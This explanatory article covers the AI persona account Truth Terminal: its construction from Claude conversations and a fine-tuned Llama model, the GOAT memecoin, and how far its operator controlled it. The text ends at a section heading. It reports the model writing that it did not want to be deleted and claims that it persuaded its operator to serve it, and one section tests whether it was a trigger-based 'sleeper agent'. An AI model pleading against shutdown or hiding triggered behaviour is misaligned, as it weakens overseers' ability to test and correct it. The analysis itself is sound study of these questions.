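# Truth Terminal and AI persona accounts in social media and crypto markets

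## What are AI persona accounts and memecoins?

An AI persona account is a social media account whose posts come from a language model writing as a consistent character. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, which has posted on X, formerly Twitter, since June 2024. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created it. Its character is a crude, needy, half-mystical adolescent fixated on an obscene picture from the early web.

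A memecoin is a crypto token based on a joke or trend, and its price depends on attention rather than earnings. In October 2024, a person with no connection to Ayrey created the memecoin Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) from a running joke in Truth Terminal's posts. The account endorsed it, traders bought it, and within weeks its total market value exceeded $1 billion. Other developers then launched AI characters with their own tokens.

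### How a language model takes on a character

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works in small pieces, which may be whole words or parts of words. (Engineers call these pieces tokens, but they have nothing to do with crypto tokens.) Given everything written so far, the model computes a score *s* for each piece in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

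p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. The software draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This is called sampling. Suppose the vocabulary had only three pieces, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the most likely piece drops to 51 per cent and the least likely rises to 19, so the text becomes less predictable.

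Because of the random draw, the same opening leads to different text on each run. An operator can ask for several continuations and keep only one, and the model will still have written every word. Ayrey described working this way in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Zarinah Agnew for the Collective Intelligence Project. He said he selects among branches of text and steers towards the novel ones.

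A base model is a language model that has been trained on a vast body of text but not yet trained to be helpful. It continues whatever text it is given. Blake Dodge, in an article on Truth Terminal for the newsletter Pirate Wires, gives the example of a request for help with homework, to which a base model might respond "I have to get it done tonight", since a student could plausibly write that next. Companies turn a base model into an assistant model, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT, by training it further under human supervision until it reliably gives polite and useful replies.

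Ayrey regards the helpful assistant as one more role. He told Agnew that language models are simulators that can write many kinds of character, and that they write conversations with a computer helper because companies trained them to. If he is right, a persona account and an ordinary chatbot work the same way and differ in the character someone chose. His description fits how these systems are made, but it does not settle whether a model has anything like wishes behind the role.

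There are two common ways to produce a character, and an operator can combine them. The cheaper way is prompting. The operator puts a text before the conversation, such as a description of a ship's cat with strong political views and a few sample posts, and the model continues in that character. The model itself doesn't change, so an operator can create a new character within minutes by writing a new prompt. But the rest of the text also influences the model, so a long conversation or a determined stranger can pull it out of character. Ayrey used prompting in the Infinite Backrooms, his website of automated conversations between two instances of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Dodge, one instance had a prompt full of themes such as consciousness and self-awareness, and the other had a prompt, then circulating among hobbyists, that made it simulate a computer.

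Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of text. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its scores, so that text like the examples becomes more probable. The character then appears without any instruction, along with whatever else was in the examples, including habits the operator never meant to teach. Truth Terminal is a fine-tuned model. Ayrey started from Llama 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and trained it on perhaps 500 megabytes of text, much of it from his own conversations with Claude. The character turned out much cruder than he had planned.

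### What sets a persona account apart

Automated accounts existed long before language models, and most are not persona accounts. A scheduled-post bot publishes text that a person wrote in advance or that comes from a simple template, such as one line of a novel every hour or an earthquake alert. Its operator could list every possible post, or at least every form a post could take, in advance. This is impossible for a persona account because its model writes new text and can reply to strangers.

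Spammers use many accounts to push the same link, scam or slogan, usually while passing for ordinary people. They may well use a language model to vary the wording, so the technology no longer distinguishes spam bots from AI persona accounts. A persona account differs in having a distinct character, with a recognisable voice that develops over months and attracts followers. In the cases relevant here, the operator also says openly that a machine writes the posts.

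AI persona accounts most closely resemble human-run parody accounts, which also sustain a comic character. They differ only in who writes the posts, and readers cannot verify that from the feed. A person could write every post and credit it to a model, or rewrite the model's drafts until little of them remained. Unless an operator publishes logs, the public must rely mainly on the operator's word.

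The definition also leaves open who publishes the posts. In mid-July 2024 Ayrey wrote of Truth Terminal that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a crypto newsletter's timeline from October 2024, also describes the model writing the posts and Ayrey approving them. Human approval means that a person chooses or clears a model's outputs before they take effect. An AI persona account can have human approval, but it is then not autonomous in the sense that many headlines about Truth Terminal implied.

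### Tokens, wallets and memecoins

A crypto token is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep matching copies of. The entry records how many units an address holds. Most of the tokens in this story are on the Solana blockchain, where transactions are fast and cheap.

A wallet is the means of controlling an address. It uses two linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The public key yields the address, which anyone can see. The private key is secret, and the network moves funds out of the address only when a transaction carries a digital signature that only this key can produce. Only someone with the private key can move the money, whatever the wallet is called. Control of the private keys is called custody. The phrase "Truth Terminal's wallet" links a wallet to a character but doesn't identify who has the key.

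Anyone can send tokens to a crypto address without the owner's consent, so the contents of a wallet may not reflect anything its owner did. An unsolicited gift of tokens is called an airdrop (the word also covers a project's planned giveaways to its users), and it costs the sender almost nothing if the sender has just created the tokens. By early February 2025, people had sent more than 700 copycat and spam coins to Donald Trump's wallet, apparently to suggest that he backed them. In October 2024, the Substack newsletter amistrongeryet passed on a report that people kept airdropping new memecoins to Truth Terminal in the hope that it would promote them. Blockworks found that all the GOAT in Ayrey's wallet and the bot's had also arrived as gifts.

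Memecoins go back to Dogecoin, which two software engineers released as a joke in 2013. Unlike a share in a company, a memecoin usually gives its holder no claim on profits or anything else, so holders gain only if somebody later pays more. Its price follows whatever people are talking about. When the video game Grand Theft Auto VI came out in November 2026, a themed token called DacityCoin reached $18 million, as Francis reported in *GTA 6 Meme Coins* (2026). Trading on PumpSwap, the exchange attached to the site pump.fun, doubled for a day, but memecoins in general stayed weak.

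Pump.fun is a launchpad, a website that makes creating a token about as easy as opening an email account. The user supplies a name, a short symbol and a picture, and the site issues the tokens and immediately opens a market where a formula raises the price as people buy. The creator doesn't need any connection to the person, animal or joke the token is named after. By October 2024 there were millions of memecoins on Solana. Blockworks described 99.9 per cent of them as half-baked attempts to latch onto real events, so a coin with months of strange AI-written lore behind it stood out.

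The usual measure of a token's size is market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. On 25 June 2026 one GOAT cost $0.0123 (Edgeman, 2026, *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week*). There are about a billion GOAT tokens, so the market capitalisation was roughly $12.3 million. The claim that Truth Terminal became the first AI millionaire rests on the same calculation. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey's wallet and the bot's together held about 0.3 per cent of all GOAT when the market capitalisation was $450 million. That share was worth $1.35 million on paper, because tokens received as gifts had risen in price.

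A memecoin's total value on paper applies the price of the latest trade, which may have been tiny, to every token in existence. A large holder could not sell everything at that price, because selling pushes it down. Many memecoins trade against a pool, a shared pot of tokens and dollars that sets prices so that the number of tokens times the number of dollars stays constant. Suppose a pool contains 50 million GOAT and $615,000, which matches the June 2026 price of $0.0123, and a holder has another 50 million GOAT, about 5 per cent of the supply, also worth $615,000 on paper. If the holder sells all of it into the pool, the pool's tokens double to 100 million, so its dollars must halve to $307,500. The holder receives the other $307,500, before fees, and the price falls to a quarter of what it was. That $307,500 is the holding's realisable value, which is what a holder would receive by selling,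 given that the sale pushes the price down. This pool is invented, and the price would fall less in a larger one, but for thinly traded tokens the gap between paper value and realisable value can be very wide.

### The Truth Terminal case in outline

- 19 March 2024: Ayrey launched the Infinite Backrooms. The two Claude instances went on to produce the Goatse Gospel, a parody religion built on the obscene picture, and on 20 April Ayrey published a mock research paper about it with Claude as co-author.
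- 17 June 2024: Truth Terminal put out its first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Some accounts, Dodge's among them, place the launch in July, when the bot first drew a crowd.
- 8 July 2024: The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began a public exchange with the account and agreed to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Until then, Burt Helm writes in *It’s AI! It’s Crypto—It’s Crypto Meets AI!*, Ayrey's experiments had been a quirky passion project.
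- 10 October 2024: An unrelated person created GOAT on pump.fun, and Truth Terminal endorsed it the same day. Know Your Meme has the market capitalisation above $150 million by 14 October. Dodge gives the later peak as $1.3 billion.
- January 2025: Fartcoin, another memecoin that took its idea from the bot, reached $2.4 billion. Ayrey announced a foundation to manage Truth Terminal's intellectual property and wallet, along with the private sale of part of its Fartcoin, as reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025).
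- 25 June 2026: GOAT's market capitalisation stood at $12.33 million, less than 1 per cent of its peak.
- July 2026: The bot was still on X and had no app or chat window of its own, and Ayrey still decided which replies went out, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a crypto directory entry. A second directory entry, The Grid's *truth terminal*, listed the agent as live and "semi-autonomous", though a directory label is thin evidence of how much an account actually posts.

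## How was Truth Terminal built?

Ayrey built Truth Terminal in stages over about three months, starting with the two Claude instances of the Infinite Backrooms and ending with the fine-tuned Llama model. Most of what outsiders know about the later stages comes from Ayrey, and published accounts differ on the data, the model and the month.

### Two instances of Claude

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. Ayrey used Claude 3 Opus through the company's API, and at first he wrote his side of the conversations himself. According to Dodge, he treated the model as an intelligent and cautious being, brought up subjects such as consciousness or disappearing into the void, and pushed a little further each time it went along. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse requests for drug recipes but had written few rules for metaphysics, so these conversations could go on for a long time without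 a refusal. Because the conversations took up his evenings, Ayrey decided to automate them.

The automated version was the Infinite Backrooms. The instance that simulated a computer presented a command line, a text-only screen where a user types instructions. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* traces its prompt to one posted on 15 March by an X user called karan4d. Know Your Meme describes the second instance, which used the simulated computer, as Claude in its default state, whereas Dodge writes that Ayrey had steeped it in ideas about self-awareness. An early transcript fits both descriptions. The second Claude had no elaborate character to play, but the conversation opened with a long, friendly message that invited it to explore the limits of its own thinking and promised that a person was on hand to stop the session.

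A short program then passed messages between the two instances. It sent one instance the whole conversation so far, with the other instance's messages labelled as if they came from a user, and added the reply to the transcript. Then it swapped the labels and did the same with the other instance. Neither instance had any memory beyond the transcript, and nobody had to type anything after the conversation started.

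Each instance's output became the other's input, so one odd remark made others more likely. In ordinary use, a person keeps bringing the conversation back to the task. A longer conversation also gives any given subject more chances to come up. A subject with a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any one message has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of appearing at least once in 50 messages. Once it appears, both instances continue from a transcript that includes it.

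The Backrooms site soon held more than 200 conversations, and in March 2025 Dodge reported 9,000. Ayrey estimated that in about a third of the conversations, the instances arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They wrote scenes in which they evaporated into a void, or tried to merge and finish each other's sentences.

Later tests suggest that much of this mysticism came from Claude rather than Ayrey's prompts. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes a finding that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, moved strongly towards consciousness and spiritual themes in long conversations, although nobody had trained it to. When testers let the models end conversations, the models usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but had not reached the mystical stage. Ayrey's program didn't let the models end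 conversations early. The tendency doesn't explain the obscene picture, though, which became the basis of a religion in only one of thousands of conversations.

Ayrey prompted Claude, in part with the help of other copies of Claude. According to some early reports, he instead fine-tuned it on text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for crude humour, and turned up its temperature. But Anthropic did not release the weights of Opus, so an outsider could not retrain it as Ayrey later retrained Llama. The developer interface also did not accept a temperature above 1, which was already the default. Prompting Claude left Ayrey dependent on Anthropic, which could change the model, while a model he had downloaded would stay the same. On 3 April the X user deepfates objected to an update to Claude that may have made the Backrooms less esoteric.

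### From transcripts to a training set

The conversation about the picture produced the Goatse Gospel, which became the case study in Ayrey's mock research paper of 20 April. He drafted the paper with another instance of Claude that had played no part in the Backrooms. It proposed the word "LLMtheisms" for religions that language models make up. The paper also restated a joke from one long transcript in a compact form, with a name, an argument and a fixed vocabulary, which is easier for a model to learn from than the transcript.

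Ayrey believed that Truth Terminal picked up its goatse obsession from the paper. In a post of 21 October 2024, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he wrote that two AIs had produced a "maladaptive meme virus" and that it had entered a language model "via my process of writing a shitpost of a research paper". According to Know Your Meme, the bot became obsessed after Ayrey connected it to the two Claudes in the Backrooms. He did connect it to them, and the entry reproduces an exchange in which one Claude reprimands it for bringing up goatse yet again, but by then the bot already had the habit. The entry also wrongly describes Truth Terminal as a Claude model. Ayrey's account of the origin is better evidence because he assembled the training data.

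Ayrey was trying to make a copy of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly. Hobbyists already knew the technique. Willison's *Replacing my best friends with an LLM trained on 500,000 group chat messages* describes how Izzy Miller fine-tuned an earlier LLaMA model in 2023 on seven years of group chat with five college friends. Miller extracted the messages from the database on a Mac, converted them into training examples and ran publicly available training code to produce a model that could simulate the chat. Ayrey's logs were conversations between himself and Claude, and he wanted a model that would write his side.

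Accounts differ on how much text Ayrey used. He told Agnew it was "maybe 500 megabytes". In another account, he used about 500 of the most bizarre Backrooms conversations, plus the paper. These can't both describe the same plain text. Five hundred megabytes of English is roughly 500 million characters, or 85 million words. Spread over 500 conversations, that is 170,000 words each, more than the roughly 150,000 words Claude 3 Opus could take in at once.

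The way programs prepare chat logs for training could explain the gap. Many of them turn each message, together with everything before it, into a separate example. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages of equal length and takes up 50 kilobytes. The first example contains one message, the second contains two, and so on up to 40, so together they take up 50 × 41 / 2 = 1,025 kilobytes. Five hundred such conversations would fill about 500 megabytes but contain only 25 megabytes of distinct text. This is only a possible explanation, since Ayrey's "maybe" was imprecise.

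The two descriptions also differ about whose words were in the training set, which matters more for the resulting character. Both speakers in the Backrooms transcripts are Claude, so a model trained on them alone would have had little chance to learn how Ayrey writes. Yet Ayrey told Agnew that the first time he turned the model on, it started speaking to him the way he speaks, so his own chat logs must have made up a substantial part of the data. The set was most likely a mixture, with most of the voice coming from the logs and most of the religion from the Backrooms material and the paper.

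### The sampling error

Ayrey told Dodge that the crudeness was an accident. Because of a mistake in his code for building the training set, most of the data consisted of passages in which he had said something that made Claude refuse. Some were requests for memes that combined goatse with the Minions cartoon characters. He had wanted a model with his curiosity and self-reflection, but Dodge described the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking version of Ayrey as a teenager, when he spent his time on web forums and trolled other players in World of Warcraft.

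A model trained on dialogue learns what each speaker tends to write, and the clone was meant to write Ayrey's lines. In a passage that ends with Claude declining, Ayrey's line is the provocation. The error therefore gave the clone many examples of how to provoke, rather than how to refuse.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. In fine-tuning, an example that appears 20 times counts 20 times. Let f be the share of provocations among all of a person's messages, and suppose the code picks each provocation r times as often as any other message. Their share of the training set is then

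f′ = rf / (rf + 1 − f)

If f is 5 per cent and r is 20, f′ is 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who is provocative in one message out of twenty can end up with a clone that has learned mostly from provocations. Messages that draw refusals also tend to share a tone and a sense of humour, which the model learns along with the topics. It then uses that tone and humour when writing about poetry, money or anything else, so readers see a consistent personality.

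This account rests on Ayrey's word, which he gave in early 2025, when a comic origin story was already part of the bot's appeal. It is consistent with his looser remark to Agnew that the training data was "a sort of corruption" of his own chats. Deliberately choosing bizarre conversations could also have produced a strange and obscene model, without any coding error. The bot's voice counts against this explanation, because its posts read like those of a teenage boy on a forum, while the Claudes in the Backrooms wrote mock scripture and esoteric poetry. This suggests that Ayrey's provocations were a large part of the training data, though it doesn't show whether he over-sampled them by mistake.

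The training data could also explain the bot's most affecting lines. In its first conversations with Ayrey, the model wrote that it didn't want him to delete it and that it felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it. Ayrey found this disturbing and told Agnew he'd had a minor existential crisis over how easy the bot had been to make. But he had trained the model on material full of talk about machine consciousness, and Meta had already trained it on a vast body of text that included plenty of fiction about thinking machines. A model trained on such text would probably write these lines whether or not it felt anything.

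### Which Llama, and when

Ayrey has named the model only as Llama 70B, which could be any of several Llama models Meta has released with about 70 billion weights. Many accounts specify Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, five weeks after Truth Terminal's first post. Llama 3 was available before that post. Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast about language models, covered it on 21 April. Llama 3 70B is therefore the most probable starting point, though Llama 2 also came in that size. Ayrey could have moved the character to Llama 3.1 later by repeating the training on the newer model, which would explain why many accounts name that version.

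The Llama version affected how much text the bot could process at once. Llama 3 could process about 6,000 words, and Llama 3.1 about 96,000. If Ayrey began with Llama 3, the early posts depended heavily on a short stretch of recent text.

The evidence for a start in June is much stronger than for July. X dates every post, and Know Your Meme shows the first post, on 17 June, and a reply from Ayrey in the bot's threads the same day. Helm writes that Ayrey released the bot in spring, which in the northern hemisphere just includes 17 June but not July. Dodge writes that Ayrey woke up with the idea for the clone one July morning and opened the X account that month. The account was already posting by then, but hardly anyone had noticed, and its first post had only 40 likes four months later.

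The July date could be partly right if Ayrey replaced the model behind the account early that month. An operator can do this without followers noticing more than a change of tone. But Dodge also says the X account was opened in July, so a slip of memory is the simpler explanation.

Before it had an X account, the model talked with other chatbots on a server in Discord, a group chat service. To post on X, it wrote a command followed by the text of the post into a simulated terminal. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* describes Truth Terminal as having come out of the Infinite Backrooms, which was the source of both its interface and its training text. The terminal's text included a reminder that the model sometimes got stuck on one line of thought and should go back to posting.

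### Was the model a "sleeper agent"?

Some writers on AI safety have described Truth Terminal as a sleeper agent. In AI research, this means a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then behaves very differently. Researchers have deliberately built such models, for example with the date as the trigger. They worry that a developer could test a model thoroughly without supplying the trigger, then release it believing it was safe.

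The argument rests on the order of the early posts. From 17 June to 4 July, the account published general musings and mild jokes, and did not mention goats, 4chan or goatse. One early post described a dream of being a machine learning model stuck in a loop. On 5 July the bot announced that it was switching its main source of new information from X to 4chan's paranormal board. Late that day its posts became cruder and began to mention goats. Two days later a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts", and about three hours later it replied with "goatse_gospels". (Know Your Meme dates this reply to 7 July and other sources date it to the early hours of 8 July, probably because of time zones.) The account rarely dropped the subject after that. According to the sleeper theory, the fixation was dormant until 4chan triggered it.

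Ordinary fine-tuning explains the same posts more simply. Ayrey's training data contained the Goatse Gospel, so fine-tuning made the theme more likely in general. It was still unlikely after a neutral opening but much more likely after talk of 4chan and shitposts, because those words often appear near goatse in the training data and on the web. Every language model depends on context in this way. A model trained on cookbooks will seldom mention saffron in a conversation about tax, but it soon will if someone brings up paella. The bot's first reference was to "goatse_gospels", the name of the doctrine in Ayrey's material, and not to the old picture alone. This fits the simpler explanation and shows where the theme came from, but it doesn't rule out a sleeper agent, which would have learned the theme from the same material.

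The two explanations predict different behaviour in the quiet weeks. A sleeper agent should almost never raise the subject before the trigger appears, whereas a model with an ordinary leaning should mention it occasionally. Suppose such a model had a 1 per cent chance of raising the subject in any post and published 200 posts before July. The chance of no mention at all would be 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. On these invented numbers, the silence favours the sleeper theory by a factor of seven or eight, which is modest evidence. Ayrey's selection of posts weakens it further, because followers saw only the posts he approved. He also told Dodge that the model had a penchant for the Goatse Gospel when he first turned it on. If he remembered this correctly, the theme was active all along but missing from the public feed.

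The sleeper theory doesn't fit the bot's later behaviour well. A trigger has to be present to work, but the bot kept bringing up goatse for months in conversations on many subjects, including those in the Backrooms where a Claude scolded it. Ordinary feedback can explain the persistence. Ayrey had given the model access to its earlier posts and conversations, so once they mentioned goatse, each new post started from text that already contained the theme. The same loop had carried the two Claudes away from everyday subjects in March.

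No one trained the model to hide anything. Ayrey's account of the coding error describes a model that learned too much from one kind of message, not one that learned to change its behaviour in a particular way when it saw a particular signal. A model could in principle learn this by accident, but a few weeks of filtered posts are weak evidence that it did.

An experiment with the original weights could settle the question. Researchers would run the model many thousands of times on openings that mention 4chan, equally crude openings that don't, and neutral ones, then count how often goatse appears in each group. If the model were a sleeper agent, the rate would be near zero except after the trigger. If it had learned an ordinary association, the rate would rise gradually from neutral to crude to 4chan openings, with some mentions even in the neutral group. Whatever the result, the writers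 who raised the alarm have a point about testing, because anyone who judged the model by its first three weeks of public posts would have missed the trait that made it famous.

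## Who decides what Truth Terminal says and does?

The model writes Truth Terminal's posts, and Ayrey decides which of them the public sees. In 2024 he also had the account's log-ins and controlled its wallet, as he said at the time. But when Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, released a podcast about the bot on 22 October 2024, it described an "autonomous chatbot" that generated its content independently. "Autonomous" can refer to several separate powers, and a model can have one without the others.

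### How a post comes about

Published logs and Ayrey's own remarks show roughly how the account produced a post in 2024:

1. A program puts together the text that the model will continue. It looks like a session at a computer terminal and includes recent material from X, such as replies to the bot, and some of the model's earlier output.
2. The model continues the text. To post, it writes the command "twitter post" and then the message in quotation marks. It can also add the address of a picture.
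3. The software generates several continuations from the same point. Ayrey reads them, picks one and can generate more from there, working his way down a branching tree of possible texts.
4. Ayrey approves a message, and it appears on X.
5. The message and the replies to it become part of the text for later rounds.

A post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events reproduces one of these logs. The terminal's text calls the posting command the model's "best friend", so Ayrey's set-up partly explains even the model's habit of posting. The account of the selection step comes from Ayrey himself, who told Agnew, "I select branches".

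Human approval was probably the rule in 2024, but the evidence doesn't show that it covered every post. Blockworks described Ayrey as approving the posts, which would include the one endorsing GOAT. But in October 2024, Ettinger reported in the Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, that Ayrey said he had the log-ins and did not post to the account. These statements are compatible if he meant that he never wrote posts himself. Ayrey also said he had deleted two posts, both showing the goatse picture, which is odd if he had approved everything beforehand. He may have changed his mind, approved the words before seeing the picture, or let some posts out unread. He said he was monitoring the bot in real time, which sounds more like watching posts appear than approving each one first.

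### What selection changes

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Both claims could be true even if he chose which tweets to post, but choosing them would change how often each kind of tweet appears.

Suppose 5 per cent of the model's drafts mention a certain theme, and the operator reads twenty drafts for each post. The chance that at least one of them mentions the theme is

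1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If an operator chooses each post from twenty drafts, a theme that appears in one draft out of twenty can appear in 64 per cent of posts, provided the operator picks it whenever it turns up. Followers will think the model is obsessed with it. Selection can also hide a theme. If half of all drafts mention it, the chance that all twenty do is about one in a million, so an operator who dislikes it can keep it out of the feed almost indefinitely.

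Published posts also influence later drafts. If a run of posts on the theme raises its share of drafts from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of twenty drafts contains it rises to 88 per cent. The audience adds to this effect by replying to the posts it enjoys. In a post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that audience reinforcement put "evolutionary pressure" on the character.

Still, the operator contributes very little of the text. Choosing one draft out of twenty supplies at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, about as much as four or five yes-or-no answers. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-character post contains roughly 200 bits. The model therefore supplies almost all of the jokes and phrasing. The person selecting drafts may largely determine the choice of subject, which makes an account look as if it has a goal. All the percentages here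 are invented, and Ayrey's real effect depends on how many drafts he read and how consistently he chose.

Traders cared about whether a person was typing the posts. On 21 October 2024, a spelling mistake convinced many that one was. GOAT lost half its value in a day, as Hoang reported in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (2024), and partly recovered after Ayrey explained the mistake. He said the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X in a session, because it began to imitate what it had read. Language models do imitate the text they are given, and this one had learned from informal chat logs, so a typo is weak evidence of who wrote a post. The price drop also showed that Ayrey had a financial interest in the answer, since he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, according to The Defiant, though he said he had not traded any of it.

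### Who held which power

An account like Truth Terminal involves at least nine powers. The table shows who held each of them.

| Power | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing posts | The model | The model |
| Selecting among drafts | Ayrey | Ayrey, who was still holding some posts back in March 2025 |
| Publishing | Ayrey, perhaps with exceptions | Ayrey, at least for replies, as of July 2026 |
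| Choosing whom to answer | The model drafted replies and Ayrey could withhold them | Ayrey, with a filter on crypto-related interactions |
| Holding the X log-ins | Ayrey | Probably Ayrey |
| Holding the wallet keys | Ayrey | People acting for a foundation, which Ayrey set up in January 2025 |
| Trading | Ayrey, who promised to leave the token holdings alone for the time being | People acting for the foundation |
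| Signing contracts | Ayrey | The foundation's human custodians |
| Changing the model or switching it off | Ayrey | Ayrey |

Ayrey built a filter that reduced the bot's crypto interactions after GOAT made the account a target. Fans and scammers had created thousands of coins in the bot's honour and messaged it constantly, hoping for a mention. Dodge reported in Pirate Wires that the bot once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Dodge does not explain whether the filter removed incoming messages before the model processed them or blocked drafts afterwards. If it removed incoming messages, Ayrey would be controlling the model's input as well as what it published.

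In the bathtub incident, either Ayrey approved a token promotion that the bot had written in response to a joke threat, or nobody checked the post. Either way, his supervision seems to have been loose when the account was busiest. By March 2025 he was certainly withholding some material. He told Dodge that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma to work with the bot, partly because of things he did not let it tweet.

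Ayrey's statements about money are clearer. He wrote in October 2024 that the wallet "is managed by me" and that its token holdings would not change until a transparent governance process was in place. That month he also acknowledged a "strong pull" towards letting the bot transact on the blockchain, but called this the least interesting part of the project. His comment implies that the bot could not yet make transactions itself. On 23 October Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to set up a wallet for the bot because Ayrey managed the existing one, according to CryptoRank's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto wallet*.

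A person was also involved in actions outside X that the bot had supposedly taken by itself. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal had created a website for GOAT and co-registered the domain name. The attempt to register the name used Ayrey's own two-factor authentication, an extra log-in check that a company sends to its customer, according to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*. A person also had to sort out a fault with the domain company.

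### The $1,000 image generator

The best-known claim that Truth Terminal spent money comes from Andreessen, who told the story on the a16z podcast in October 2024. A transcript appeared the next day as ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024). It seems to have been translated into another language and back (goatse became "gochi"), so its exact wording is unreliable, but the outline is clear. In his account, after he sent the $50,000 in bitcoin, the bot was frustrated that it could produce only text. It negotiated with Ayrey and gave him $1,000 of it to connect an image generator, then wrote prompts for pictures and posted the results.

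Andreessen was not a party to this deal. He said that Ayrey had sent him many of the bot's chat logs, and that they convinced him the model really produced such text. His account of the payment therefore probably comes from Ayrey or those logs. The account is reasonable evidence that the model generated a request for a way to make images, that Ayrey discussed a price with it, and that he built the tool.

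The evidence that the model paid for anything is weak. Andreessen said that Ayrey had given the bot a bitcoin wallet and access to it, but he also said that sending the grant was in reality the same as sending money to Ayrey. Ettinger could not tell whether the bot interacted with the wallet at all. In mid-October, three months after the grant, Ayrey was still planning to add software that would let the bot see its wallet balance and act on it. A model that could not check its balance is unlikely to have been making payments. The simplest interpretation is that the model wrote that it would pay, and Ayrey, who controlled the money, treated $1,000 of it as his fee.

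The Bitcoin ledger could show whether any money moved. The grant was about 0.866 bitcoin, so $1,000 at the same price was about 0.017 bitcoin. Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the grant through a series of other wallets, which would make a payment of that size harder to find. Even a matching transfer would prove only that somebody with the private key had signed it, and if Ayrey had the key, he was both payer and recipient.

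### Could an outsider check?

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that Truth Terminal's followers had no way to confirm how much Ayrey intervened. Ayrey may relay the model's output faithfully, but anyone with the account's password can post or delete messages unnoticed. A promise not to interfere doesn't solve this, because he can't deliberately forget the password and could still log in.

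Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and the crypto group Flashbots built a bot called TEE_HEE to show an alternative. They ran its control program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The program logged in to the bot's email and X accounts, replaced both passwords with ones it generated inside the sealed area, and removed linked phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It also generated a crypto wallet's private key there. The chip then issued a signed certificate identifying the exact program it was running, so outsiders could check that program against the published code.

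This arrangement takes the log-ins and the wallet key away from the developers, and the published code shows whether anyone can choose between drafts. But the language model ran on an outside service that the developers had to trust. They could also switch the machine off, and the program was designed to give them the account credentials after seven days. Truth Terminal had no such arrangement, so the evidence about its independence comes mostly from Ayrey and people he showed his logs to.

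### Persuaded or coached?

Ayrey says the model persuaded him, through its humour and "stickiness", to act on its behalf. It told him it did not want him to delete it, and he gave it an account on X and later built tools for it. He does not claim that the account ran itself. He told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was the model, the ideas in its posts (which had led strangers to create coins), or the bot as a whole, including his own selection of branches.

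Ayrey's control of the log-ins and keys does not refute this. A person with full formal control can still follow someone else's suggestions, and text can influence its reader whether or not its author has intentions. But it is hard to know what Ayrey would have done without the model's suggestions. He had set out to build a talkative copy of himself, and his earlier experiments were already public. He has also said that he decided to play a gullible AI researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding. Someone who takes on that role has agreed in advance to be persuaded, so his compliance is weak evidence that the model is persuasive.

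Critics saw the bot's independence as a performance. One X user, quoted by Ettinger, wrote that the AI had not planned anything or manipulated anyone and "was coached into saying dumb shit". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argued that Andreessen had knowingly funded a person, and that he and Ayrey played up the story of an independent machine for an audience that wanted to believe it. Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. The training data and the selection of drafts both support the claim that the bot was coached.

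The critics go too far when they suggest that Ayrey hid his role. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* states that he kept his decision-making quiet, but he had written in July 2024 that there was no unsupervised posting and in October that he managed the wallet. The coaching account also overstates how well he could control what the model wrote. If Ayrey is right about the coding error, he did not intend the character that emerged. He later withheld some of its posts and filtered its contact with crypto traders, which he would not have needed to do if it had reliably written what he wanted.

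The drafts Ayrey rejected would be the best evidence of how much he shaped the account. If goatse appeared in 5 per cent of all drafts but 60 per cent of published posts, most of the account's public obsession with it came from his choices. If the two shares were about equal, the obsession came from the model.

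## How did an AI-written parody religion spread among people?

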